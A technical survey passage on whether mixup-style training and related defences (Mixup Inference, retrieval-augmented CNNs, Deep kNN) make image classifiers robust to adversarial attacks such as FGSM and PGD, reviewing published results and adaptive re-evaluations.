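Random pairs of CIFAR-10 images have a milder form of this problem. The 50,000 training images are enough to span all 3,072 dimensions, even if they vary very little in many of them. Local mixing covers far fewer directions around each image. Two points span a line and three span a plane, so ten neighbours span at most nine dimensions. On average, a random direction has 9/3,072, or about 0.3%, of its squared length in those nine dimensions.

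*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "interpolation" for points inside the convex hull of the data, "extrapolation" for points outside the hull but still in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that the data spans, and "hyperpolation" for points outside that space. For a classifier trained only on mixtures of ten neighbours, almost any small change to the pixels is hyperpolation.

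Local mixing also penalises the gradient less in the directions it does cover. The penalty scales with the squared distance between the mixed examples, so halving the distance reduces it to a quarter.

This count of dimensions does not prove that the classifier is fragile. Each image has its own set of neighbours, and a network that learns to change its output slowly in one place may do the same elsewhere. But an attacker looks for the directions in which the output changes fastest, so training that flattens the output in nine directions and leaves it steep in a tenth still leaves the attacker a direction to use.

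### Where test images lie

Ordinary test images also lie outside the region that mixtures can reach. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, checked every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found all of them outside the convex hull of the training images. Yousefzadeh also used optimisation to find the closest point in the hull to each test image, which is the mixture of training images that best matches it. One of these mixtures used only 26 of the 50,000 training images.

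Attacks on CIFAR-10 usually move an image much less than the typical distance between training images. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the average distance between two training images was 4,838 units, and the closest two were 701 apart. The test image farthest from the hull was about 3,500 units away from it. Changing every pixel value by 8, the usual limit for an attack, moves an image by only 443 units.

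Yousefzadeh also represented each image by the 64 numbers in the last hidden layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and every test image was still outside the hull.

Such results are expected in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the convex hull of the earlier points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points.

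Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers that a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet computes for each image, and kept a random selection of them. When they kept 10 numbers, 92% of CIFAR-10 test images were inside the training hull. The share fell to 21% with 20 numbers and to zero with 30. They concluded that image classifiers nearly always extrapolate, and that being outside the hull is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier will be right.

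Balestriero and colleagues generated points along a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and new points on the curve still fell outside the hull of the old ones. The result depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve, not on the dimension of the curve itself. This partly answers the usual objection that natural images lie on a manifold with few dimensions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which appeared after this earlier result, describes deep networks as unfolding that manifold until simple interpolation along it is enough.

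Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to straighten the manifold before checking whether test images were inside the training hull. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, reduced the 128 numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer to between 2 and 16. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. With so few numbers, nearly all test images were inside the hull.

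Compression can create this result by itself. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. Many corners then wrongly appeared to lie between the others. But Bonnasse-Gahot checked that the compressed data kept the information the classifier needed, so the result is more than an artefact. The two sides are mostly describing different spaces, so both can be correct.

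Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether the hull matters. With 16 numbers per image, about half of the test images fell inside it. Distance to the nearest training image predicted the classifier's correctness much better than being inside the hull did. This is good evidence that classifiers depend on nearby training examples, and it partly supports the intuition behind local mixing.

Adversarial examples are an exception to this pattern. An attack within the usual limit moves a training image at most 443 units, less than the distance between any two training images, yet the classifier gets the altered image wrong. Being close to a training image therefore doesn't protect an input against changes an attacker has chosen. It doesn't help much if the images lie on a low-dimensional manifold either, since an attack can move an image off it.

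Mixing can still help on test images, despite the hull results. A mixture at α = 1 lies, on average, a quarter of the way from its main image towards the centre of the data. The network therefore trains mostly on points well inside the hull, yet it classifies test images better than an ordinary network. Carratino and colleagues found a small gain from moving the test images towards the centre in the same way and rescaling the output. On ImageNet with α = 0.5, this raised accuracy from 77.66% to 77.80%, but it lowered accuracy on a corrupted version of the same test set from 47.61% to 47.19%.

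### Attacks that move images towards the hull

Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, found that standard attacks, including PGD, move images towards the training hull, as measured in the network's last hidden layer. This contradicts the idea that adversarial examples work because they leave the hull. In one example from CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the image's distance to the hull from 0.845 to 0.640, and its distance to the nearest decision boundary, where the classifier changes its answer, from 2.494 to 0.0001.

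Both images were still outside the hull. Yousefzadeh gives distances for only this pair, so the typical size of the movement is unclear. But the direction makes sense, because an attack has to make the network assign the image to a different class, and the representations of the other classes lie across the hull from the original image.

The argument for a gap depends on how fast the output changes in directions that mixtures barely explore, not on whether an attack enters or leaves the convex hull of the training examples. The network can turn a tiny pixel change, in a direction where training images hardly vary, into a large change in its internal representation, in a direction where their representations vary a lot. Good behaviour between examples in the last hidden layer is of little use if the earlier layers let a small perturbation move an image's representation that far.

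Other measurements by Yousefzadeh fit this explanation. In pixel space, decision boundaries are usually very close to images and the hull is far away, but in the last hidden layer the hull was closer than the nearest boundary for 78.3% of test images. Moving test images to the closest point of the hull reduced accuracy from above 90% to 33% in pixel space but left it unchanged in the hidden layer. An image in the pixel hull may therefore still be misclassified, at least by a network with ordinary training.

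Yousefzadeh suggested detecting adversarial images by how close they are to a boundary in the hidden layer. This worked on every test image. An attack that continued well past the boundary would avoid the check, and Yousefzadeh acknowledges that such attacks may be possible.

### Boundary thickness

If the speed at which the output changes is what matters, one can try to measure it directly. Yang, Khanna and colleagues, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020), measured how far one has to travel for a classifier to change its mind gradually. Take two points that the classifier puts in classes i and j, and draw a segment between them. At each point on it, let g be the probability of class i minus the probability of class j. Boundary thickness is the average of

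(length of the segment) × (share of the segment on which a < g < b)

for chosen limits a and b. Yang and colleagues mostly used a = 0 and b = 0.75, so they measured the distance over which class i's lead falls from 75 percentage points to nothing. The first point was a training image. The second was an adversarial version of it, made with PGD, so the segment ran in a direction that an attacker would use.

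For a linear model with two classes and weights w, thickness with these limits is 1.95/‖w‖ if the segment is long enough. If the score has a slope of 10 along the low-variance feature and none along the other, the boundary is only about 0.2 thick, whereas a slope of 0.1 makes it about 20 thick.

Thickness also depends on confidence, which makes it an imperfect measure of robustness. Halving all the scores of a linear model doubles its thickness but leaves every decision unchanged, so the same adversarial examples still work. Mixup makes networks less confident, and this alone could thicken their boundaries.

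#### What mixup does to thickness

Yang and colleagues trained several types of network on CIFAR-10 in three ways. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries, followed by ordinary training with weight decay and then ordinary training without it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog, followed the same order. The three training methods differ in other ways too, so this correlation does not show that thickness caused the improvement.

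Theory suggests that mixup thickens boundaries. On a segment between examples of different classes, the lead g must fall from 1 to −1. If it falls quickly in one part, the boundary is thin there. A steady fall, which the linear-label rule trains for, makes the thinnest part as thick as possible. *Supplementary Materials of “Boundary Thickness and Robustness in Learning Models”* proves that a classifier with zero mixup loss is optimal in this sense. The proof covers only segments between training examples, and it is unclear whether the result holds when the loss is low but not zero.

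Measured boundaries were much thicker on segments between random training images than on segments towards adversarial examples, for mixup and for both kinds of ordinary training. Yang and colleagues explained this by the tilt of the boundary. A segment that crosses a thin boundary at a shallow angle stays inside it for a long distance, while an adversarial perturbation goes straight through. A classifier's output can therefore change slowly between training examples and still change quickly in the direction that an attacker chooses.

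An artificial dataset shows how such thin boundaries can arise. Its points form 81 squares arranged like a chessboard, with the two colours as classes and gaps of 0.6 between squares. The other 98 dimensions contain noise. The network learned the chessboard pattern, which gives a thick boundary. Yang and colleagues then shifted each square up or down in a third dimension. With a shift of 0.05, the network no longer used the chessboard pattern and instead separated the classes in the third dimension, where they were much closer together. They did not train on this data with mixup, but the third dimension plays the same role as the low-variance feature in the earlier example.

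#### Mixing with noise

Yang and colleagues also designed noisy mixup, which covers more directions. It replaces a training image with random noise with a probability of one half before mixing. The noise has its own label, "NONE", so CIFAR-10 gets an eleventh class. Because each pixel of the noise is random, the mixtures vary in every direction, including those in which natural images hardly differ.

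They also tried a version that includes noise images but never mixes them with real ones, to check whether the new class helps by itself. Clean accuracy in the table is accuracy on the unaltered test images.

| Dataset and network | Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Mixup | 96.0 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Mixup with unmixed noise class | 95.3 | 82.1 |
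| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Noisy mixup | 94.4 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Mixup | 78.3 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Noisy mixup | 72.2 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Mixup | 79.3 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Noisy mixup | 75.5 | 55.5 |

Noisy mixup thickened the boundary further and improved accuracy on corrupted images in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, 3.6 points of the 5.1-point gain came from the noise class alone, without mixing noise with real images. On CIFAR-100 with the smaller network, noisy mixup gained 1.2 points on corrupted images but lost 6.1 on clean ones. With the larger network, the drop in clean accuracy was 3.8 points.

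Better accuracy on corrupted images does not imply much resistance to attacks, because random changes mostly cancel out. In a linear model with 3,072 weights of equal size, random noise moves the score as far as an attack does only if its standard deviation is about 55 times the attacker's limit on each pixel. A model trained with noisy mixup correctly classified 83.6% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but only 11.7% of images altered by PGD within the usual limit.

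## What happens when mixup-trained models are attacked

Mixup alone makes image classifiers more accurate under many single-step attacks, but gives them almost no protection against attacks that take many steps. The original mixup experiments showed both results, and later tests, including some on vision transformers, broadly agree. A related defence, which also mixes images at test time, looked much stronger until it was tested against an attack designed to account for the mixing.

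### The first tests

Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two in the ordinary way and one with mixup. Their attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the white-box tests, they attacked each network using its own gradients. In the transfer tests, they made adversarial examples for one of the ordinary networks and tried them on the other two.

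| Attack | Ordinary training, error (%) | Mixup, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | 90.7 | 75.2 |
| I-FGSM with ten steps, white-box | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| FGSM, transferred | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| I-FGSM with ten steps, transferred | 57.3 | 40.9 |

Under white-box FGSM, the mixup network classified 24.8% of the images correctly and the ordinary network 9.3%. Under a ten-step version of the attack, these shares fell to 0.4% and 0.1%. When an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five, mixup did slightly worse than ordinary training under the ten-step attack, with 4.2% correct against 6.6%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that neither network was robust to the ten-step attack.

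Mixup did better in the transfer tests, but these tests favour it. Adversarial examples usually transfer best between similar networks, and a second ordinary ResNet-101 is more like the first than a mixup network is. An attacker who expected mixup could train a mixup network and use it to make the adversarial examples. The transfer results show some resistance to an attacker who uses an ordinary network, but they probably overstate the resistance to one who guesses the training method.

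*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) moved the mixing inside the network. For each batch, it picks a layer at random and runs the images through the network up to that layer. It then mixes pairs of internal representations and their labels, using the same weight for both, and runs the mixtures through the remaining layers. Ordinary mixup is the special case in which the chosen layer is always the input.

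The gains against FGSM were large. The table gives accuracy on the attacked images.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Mixup (%) | Manifold Mixup (%) | Adversarial training with PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.32 | 71.51 | 77.50 | 56.10 |
| SVHN | 21.49 | 56.98 | 65.91 | 72.80 |

Anyone who tested defences on CIFAR-10 only with FGSM would choose the wrong one. Under FGSM, both kinds of mixing appear to beat adversarial training by a wide margin, though the comparison is rough because Verma and colleagues took the adversarial training figures from earlier work. Under PGD, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy, whereas Verma and colleagues found that Manifold Mixup brought no significant improvement.

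Verma and colleagues expected this weakness, because their method trains the network only in the directions that lead from one example to another. Their main theorem doesn't rule it out. It shows that Manifold Mixup's loss can reach zero if the number of dimensions in the mixed layer is at least the number of classes minus one, and that the output is then a linear function of that layer. But the proof assumes the earlier layers can map each training image to any point in the hidden space, and it doesn't limit how far a small change to the pixels can move a representation.

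These experiments are now mostly of historical interest as evidence about robustness. Tramèr and colleagues regard results from FGSM, a one-step attack, as useful mainly for spotting masked gradients, since a multi-step attack should always do better. *S²-FracMix* (2026), which proposes a new variant of mixup, still uses FGSM as its only adversarial attack when comparing six mixing methods on CIFAR-100. Even against this attack, the best method had an error rate of 72.52%, and CutMix had one of 88.24%.

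### Why many steps succeed where one fails

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM already finds the worst allowed change, so PGD's further steps add nothing. If PGD is a much stronger attack than FGSM, the classifier's output must be nonlinear within the region the attacker can reach.

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Let u and v be the changes to the two inputs, each limited to the range from −1 to 1. Let the margin be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class:

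m = 1 − 0.5u + 0.1v − uv

The original image has u = v = 0 and a margin of 1, so the classifier labels it correctly. Based on the slope at that point, FGSM raises u to 1 and lowers v to −1. This increases the margin to 1.4, which moves the image further from being misclassified.

PGD starts in the same direction as FGSM but takes small steps. Once u has passed 0.1, raising v lowers the margin, so PGD starts to raise v. It ends at u = 1, v = 1, where the margin is −0.4 and the classifier is wrong. FGSM could have reached this adversarial example but went to the wrong corner. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, FGSM tries only one of the allowed region's 2³⁰⁷² corners.

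So a training method can raise accuracy under FGSM just by changing the slope at the original image. Soft labels, which give some probability to more than one class, seem to do much of this in mixup. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, trained a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without them:

| Training method | FGSM accuracy with one-class labels (%) | FGSM accuracy with soft labels (%) |
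|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.60 | 16.67 |
| Mixup | 3.91 | 21.14 |

Softening the labels alone produced most of the improvement, while mixing the images alone produced none. This counts against the interpolation assumption, because it suggests that mixup's resistance to FGSM comes largely from making the network less certain, and much less from teaching it how to behave between examples.

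The gain against FGSM does not look like a severe case of gradient masking. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ten-step attacks were stronger than one-step attacks, and white-box attacks were stronger than transferred ones, as expected without masking. When Verma and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD with no limit on the perturbation, accuracy fell to 1% for mixup and 0% for Manifold Mixup. They took this as evidence that masking was not the main reason for their results. These checks show that the gradients can guide an attack that recomputes them at each step, but not that a gradient computed once is reliable over the whole distance FGSM covers.

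### Longer attacks

Mixup alone gives a CIFAR-10 network little protection against PGD. In *Mixup Inference*, Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) trained a ResNet-50 with mixup and attacked it on 1,000 test images, changing each pixel value by at most the usual 8/255. The network classified 93.8% of the unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 3.6% after 10 steps of PGD, 3.2% after 50 and 3.1% after 200. On CIFAR-100, 200 steps reduced accuracy from 74.2% to 5.2%.

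Even the 200-step attack missed some adversarial examples. Pang and colleagues also ran a targeted version, which tries to push each image into a particular wrong class, and accuracy fell to 1% or less on both datasets. Any image pushed into a chosen wrong class is misclassified, so the ordinary attack could have succeeded on those images too, and the 3.1% was an overestimate.

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it applies to one trained network, one set of images and one limit on the perturbation. Anyone can verify the bound by running the network on the adversarial examples and checking that it misclassifies them. But when an attack fails on an image, an adversarial example may still exist within the limit, and ruling that out takes a mathematical proof about the network.

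The difference between two attack results does not reliably measure improvement. If ordinary training scores 0% under attack and mixup scores 6%, both true figures may be zero, because the attack may have worked less well on the mixup network.

The number of steps in an attack can matter a great deal. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined a defence that combined several networks in an ensemble and had a reported accuracy of 48.4% under ten-step attacks. Making the steps larger lowered its accuracy to 26%, and using 250 of these larger steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding one of a different kind brought it to zero. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* says that a sound test should use varied attacks, adapt them to the defence, and run them until more steps no longer help, and it treats these as standard checks.

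### Recent tests, including vision transformers

Wang and colleagues also attacked their networks with PGD, a multi-step attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.43% with ordinary training and 6.22% with mixup. On SVHN, mixup raised accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, from 38.78% to 53.64%, but lowered it under PGD from 9.78% to 1.36%.

The PGD attack also seems to have been weak. On CIFAR-100, the mixup network had 15.15% accuracy under PGD but only 7.53% under FGSM. An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 had 68.00% under PGD and 48.95% under FGSM. PGD takes many steps and FGSM takes only one, so PGD should do at least as much damage. The 6.22% for mixup on CIFAR-10 could therefore easily fall further under a better attack.

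*AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested mixup on a wider range of networks, including two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. The task was to identify people from near-infrared images of their veins. The results below are for a palm-vein dataset, with ten training images per person and a ten-step PGD attack. Each cell gives the accuracy with ordinary training, then with mixup.

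| Network | Unaltered images (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.55 / 93.90 | 40.93 / 18.80 | 30.45 / 4.87 |
| MobileNetv2 | 80.33 / 93.10 | 47.27 / 34.13 | 39.68 / 12.33 |
| AMPVNet (built for veins) | 75.02 / 91.80 | 22.73 / 12.40 | 15.93 / 3.45 |
| StarLKNet-S (built for veins) | 76.95 / 94.70 | 13.82 / 24.82 | 6.73 / 7.22 |
| ViT-S (vision transformer) | 61.77 / 81.12 | 2.75 / 15.47 | 0.48 / 5.23 |
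| Swin-T (vision transformer) | 76.55 / 90.87 | 0.08 / 1.07 | 0.00 / 0.02 |

Mixup improved accuracy on unaltered images by 8 to 19 points on every network. Under PGD attack, it did much worse than ordinary training on three networks and slightly better on the other three. The best accuracy under PGD on the transformers was 5.23%.

Li and colleagues also kept the attacks extremely small. Their limit was 0.2/255, which is one fortieth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10 and a fifth of the smallest brightness difference that an ordinary image file can record. Saving the altered image as such a file would erase the change, so an attacker would need access to the numbers that go into the network. The accuracy of ViT-S trained with mixup still fell from 81.12% to 5.23%. This is consistent with the theorem by Zhang, Deng and colleagues that mixup limits the loss under small attacks, because the size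 of attack the theorem covers can be close to zero.

Li and colleagues blamed the weakness on soft labels, which they thought blur the boundaries between classes and make attacks easier. Their own results make this doubtful. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to the others without mixing any images, gave ResNet-18 an accuracy of 70.37% under PGD, more than twice that of ordinary training. If soft labels alone caused the weakness, label smoothing should have caused it too. A ten-step attack can't show how much of that 70% is real robustness, but the comparison suggests that the problem on this dataset comes from mixing the images, or from combining mixing with soft labels.

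Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues used AutoAttack. This hardly matters for the networks whose accuracy under attack was already close to zero, because a stronger attack could only lower it. It matters more for the apparent gains. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared a combination of FGSM and PGD with AutoAttack across many ways of training and building image classifiers. The two agreed in nearly every case. In two cases, an improvement under FGSM and PGD did not appear under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant. A five-point gain for a transformer is small enough to need checking with AutoAttack.

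Masked gradients are also less likely to inflate a result under AutoAttack, because its Square Attack does not use gradients (*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 2025). That paper tests its networks at four perturbation limits, from 1/255 to 8/255. Testing at several limits would be useful for mixup, because accuracy at a single limit cannot distinguish a network with a little resistance from one with none.

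### Mixing at test time

Pang and colleagues thought that mixup was going to waste after training. A mixup network has learned to respond to mixtures in a fairly regular way, but at test time it normally sees only unmixed images. Their defence, Mixup Inference, mixes the test images too:

1. Draw a random clean image s from a stored set.
2. Mix it with the input x, using a fixed weight λ on the input.
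3. Run the network F on the mixture.
4. Repeat this N times with different images and average the outputs.

In symbols, the prediction is

F_MI(x) = (1/N) Σₖ F(λx + (1 − λ)sₖ)

Suppose the input is an adversarial example x₀ + δ, where x₀ is the original image and δ the perturbation. The mixture is then

λ(x₀ + δ) + (1 − λ)s = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)s] + λδ

The expression in square brackets is a mixture of two clean images, and the perturbation has shrunk from δ to λδ. With λ = 0.6, a change of 8/255 becomes 4.8/255. The perturbation also acts on this mixed image, which changes with every draw, rather than on the image the attacker designed it for.

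The defence works only if mixing reduces the perturbation's effect more than it reduces the original image's. Mixing shrinks both the perturbation and the image by the same factor, so if the network's scores were linear everywhere, the effect of the perturbation and the evidence for the correct class would both fall to 60%, and their balance would stay the same. Pang and colleagues expected the perturbation to lose more of its effect because adversarial perturbations tend to exploit irregular behaviour close to one particular image, whereas mixup makes the network's response to clean images roughly linear over long distances.

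The choice of the second image also affects the balance. In one variant, it comes from the class that the network predicts for the unmixed input. If the input is adversarial, the second image then adds evidence for the wrong class. The other variant draws from all the classes except the predicted one. With λ = 0.6 and ten classes, an ideal mixup network would then give a clean image's correct class an average score of 0.6 and each other class about 0.04, so the prediction would still be correct. Tramèr and colleagues tested this second variant, on the advice of its designers.

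Pang and colleagues originally reported large gains from the second variant. Under 200 steps of PGD, it raised the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with interpolated adversarial training, which combines mixing with adversarial training, from 42.5% to 63.3%. For a network trained with mixup alone, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 18.3%. An ordinary network reached only 6.1% with the defence, which supports the idea that the defence needs a network trained on mixtures.

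However, these attacks were oblivious, meaning they targeted the network without the mixing step, as if the attacker did not know about the defence. Almost any unexpected change to the input can spoil such an attack. Rotating each test image by a random angle raised the mixup network's accuracy to 18.2%, almost the same as mixing did. On the stronger network, mixing did better than rotation, which gave 55.9%, but much of the improvement still came from changing the input in a way the attacker did not expect.

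Pang and colleagues ran an adaptive attack, and accuracy stayed at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because an attack that accounts for a defence should usually do far better than one that ignores it. They found in the code that the attack produced several perturbations, each for a different mixture, and averaged them at the end. Averaging weak perturbations is unlikely to produce a much stronger one.

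Tramèr and colleagues instead treated the mixing and averaging as part of the classifier and attacked it as a whole, using PGD with the same limit of 8/255.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Mixup Inference, attacker unaware of it | 63.4 |
| Mixup Inference, adaptive attack by Pang and colleagues | about 57 |
| Mixup Inference, adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 43.9 |
| Same network without Mixup Inference | 42.5 |

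Nearly all of the apparent gain disappeared. The remaining 1.4 points are within the sampling error of a test on 1,000 images, and Tramèr and colleagues thought a longer or repeated attack would probably reduce them further. They stopped because each step requires running the network on many mixtures, which makes the attack slow. This slowness is a modest practical obstacle for an attacker.

The result does not prove that mixing at test time can never help, and Tramèr and colleagues were careful not to make such a claim about any technique they examined. They also attacked only the version built on adversarial training. The 42.5% came from that training, and Mixup Inference added almost nothing to it and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.7% to 84.2%.

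## A defence that maps inputs into the convex hull of their neighbours

Mixup Inference mixes each test image with random clean ones, so part of the attacked image still reaches the classifier. In *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhao and Cho (2018) instead replaced the image's features with a mixture of its neighbours' features. They based this defence on the interpolation assumption. They assumed that the convex hull of the neighbours' features is a reasonable local approximation to the data manifold, and that a classifier trained to behave linearly inside the hull will make fewer errors there. The network resisted the attacks they tried, but most of the resistance came from retrieving neighbours rather than mixing them, and they didn't try a gradient attack that accounted for the retrieval step.

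### From an image to a point in the hull

The network needs a set of candidate images to search. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Zhao and Cho used the training set, and for SVHN they used 531,000 extra images. The network classifies an image x in four steps:

1. Compute features of x with a fixed, pretrained network φ′, and retrieve the K candidates x₁, …, x_K with the closest features. K was 5 or 10.
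2. Compute features φ(x₁), …, φ(x_K) with another network φ, and take their convex hull.
3. Choose one point in the hull by giving each neighbour a weight.
4. Pass that point to the final classifier g, in place of the image's own features.

The weights in step 3 come from an attention mechanism, which scores how well each neighbour matches the input:

βₖ = φ(xₖ)ᵀ U φ(x)

αₖ = exp(βₖ) / Σⱼ exp(βⱼ)

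P(x) = Σₖ αₖ φ(xₖ)

Here U is a matrix learned in training, αₖ is the weight of neighbour k, and P(x) is the point that g classifies. For example, five neighbours with scores of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 get weights of about 0.56, 0.21, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. The weights are positive and sum to one, so P(x) always lies in the hull.

Zhao and Cho call this step a projection, but P(x) is not generally the point in the hull closest to φ(x). Finding the closest point would take too much computation, so they trained U to make the final answer accurate instead.

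On CIFAR-10, φ produces 256 numbers per image, but the convex hull of five neighbours has at most four dimensions. While the neighbours stay the same, an attacker can move the input of g only within that hull. If all five neighbours are cats and g labels the whole hull "cat", the attacker can change the label only by changing which neighbours the network retrieves. If one neighbour is a dog, shifting weight towards it may be enough to change the label.

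### Local mixup inside the hull

Keeping inputs inside the hull helps only if g's predictions are correct there. Zhao and Cho expected errors because ordinary training exposes g to very few points in any hull. They cited the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on the concentric spheres.

Their remedy, local mixup, trains g on random points from the hull. (The Local Mixup of Baena and colleagues is a different method.) Zhao and Cho's version draws the weights αₖ evenly from all possible sets of K weights, then mixes the neighbours' features and their labels:

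( Σₖ αₖ φ(xₖ), Σₖ αₖ yₖ )

One way to draw such weights is to cut the interval from 0 to 1 at K − 1 random places and use the lengths of the K pieces. Training alternates between steps on these mixtures and ordinary classification steps.

Sampling the weights uniformly covers the middle of the hull much better than its corners. With K = 5, the largest weight averages 0.46, and one neighbour gets more than 90% of the weight in only one draw in 2,000. With K = 10, the largest weight averages 0.29, and it exceeds 90% in about one draw in 100 million. If the attention mechanism gives nearly all the weight to one neighbour, g operates in a region that local mixup almost never samples.

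### What retrieval and local mixup each add

Zhao and Cho trained the network with and without local mixup, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker targets the pretrained network that supplies the retrieval features. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that moves an input across a decision boundary.

| Network | Clean (%) | FGSM, weakest (%) | FGSM, strongest (%) | I-FGSM, strongest (%) | DeepFool, strongest (%) |
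|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.15 | 14.05 | 4.22 | 2.59 | 0.34 |
| Retrieval, K = 5 | 72.57 | 42.97 | 24.55 | 45.46 | 60.96 |
| Retrieval, K = 5, local mixup | 75.60 | 46.37 | 28.11 | 48.12 | 63.55 |
| Retrieval, K = 10 | 79.52 | 52.95 | 33.77 | 55.27 | 71.14 |
| Retrieval, K = 10, local mixup | 80.80 | 53.00 | 33.47 | 54.36 | 71.26 |

Under the weakest FGSM attack, retrieval alone raises accuracy by 29 points with five neighbours and 39 with ten. Local mixup adds another 3.4 points with five neighbours and 0.05 with ten. The 3.4-point gain mostly reflects better accuracy on clean images, which rises by 3.0 points. Local mixup increases accuracy under attack from 59% to 61% of clean accuracy with five neighbours, but reduces it from 67% to 66% with ten.

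Zhao and Cho suggested that local mixup helps less with ten neighbours because it has to cover 45 pairs of neighbours instead of ten pairs. They did not test ordinary mixup in the same network, so their results do not show whether mixing neighbours works better there than mixing random examples.

Local mixup helped more on SVHN. With ten neighbours, it raised accuracy under the strongest FGSM attack from 37.73% to 43.49%, and clean accuracy from 92.19% to 92.49%. The ordinary network had 95.48% clean accuracy and 21.61% under the same attack. So local mixup can add some resistance to a weak attack like FGSM, but retrieval accounts for most of the gain over the ordinary network.

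On ImageNet, Zhao and Cho tested only ten neighbours with local mixup, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five. Clean accuracy fell from 88.98% to 77.68%. Accuracy rose only from 15% to 20.17% under FGSM, but from 3.57% to 64.97% under I-FGSM. Doubling the mean squared change allowed for I-FGSM reduced the retrieval network's accuracy to 17.67%.

### What the attacks left out

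The attacks in the CIFAR-10 table were small. Zhao and Cho measured them by the mean squared change per pixel. Their weakest FGSM setting corresponds to changing every pixel by about 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 255, and their strongest corresponds to about 5, which is below the usual limit of 8.

The comparison also gives the retrieval network an advantage, because the attacker built the adversarial examples for a separate pretrained classifier and then transferred them to the retrieval network. Transfer weakens DeepFool the most, because DeepFool stops just past the boundary of the network it targets, and another network's boundary is usually somewhere else.

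A separate set of direct attacks, in which the attacker knew everything except the candidate set and the retrieval engine, did more damage on CIFAR-10. But the gradients used in these attacks could not capture how changing a pixel would change the set of neighbours, because that set changes in jumps. Zhao and Cho believed this non-differentiable step contributed to the robustness against white-box attacks, an effect known as gradient masking.

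They did run one attack, the Boundary attack, on the complete system. It uses only the network's final answers, so it works whether or not retrieval has a gradient. The network resisted this attack best of all, which is mildly encouraging but weak evidence of real robustness.

The published version, *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples* (Zhao and Cho, 2019), added the PGD attack but still hid the retrieval step from the attacker. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 69.5% to 3.1%, and the retrieval network's fell from 60.2% to 25.9%. Choosing the K neighbours at random from a larger retrieved set raised the retrieval network's accuracy under attack to 28.4%. A rival defence that averages predictions over random crops of the image had 41.5% accuracy.

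### Attacks that follow the neighbours

Researchers have put other nearest-neighbour defences through stronger tests. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier gives an input the most common label among the k closest training examples. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduced Deep kNN, which searches for neighbours in every layer of a neural network and combines their labels. Deep kNN also gives each answer a credibility score, which should be low for adversarial examples.

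Counting neighbours gives an attacker no useful gradient, because an example either has a vote or does not. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced this sudden change with a smooth one. Their attack chooses training examples x₁, …, x_m from a wrong class and looks for a perturbation δ of the image z that minimises

Σᵢ σ( ‖xᵢ − (z + δ)‖ − η )

where η approximates the distance to the k-th neighbour and σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. Each term falls as the image moves close enough for xᵢ to get a vote. Against Deep kNN, the attack adds up these terms over all layers.

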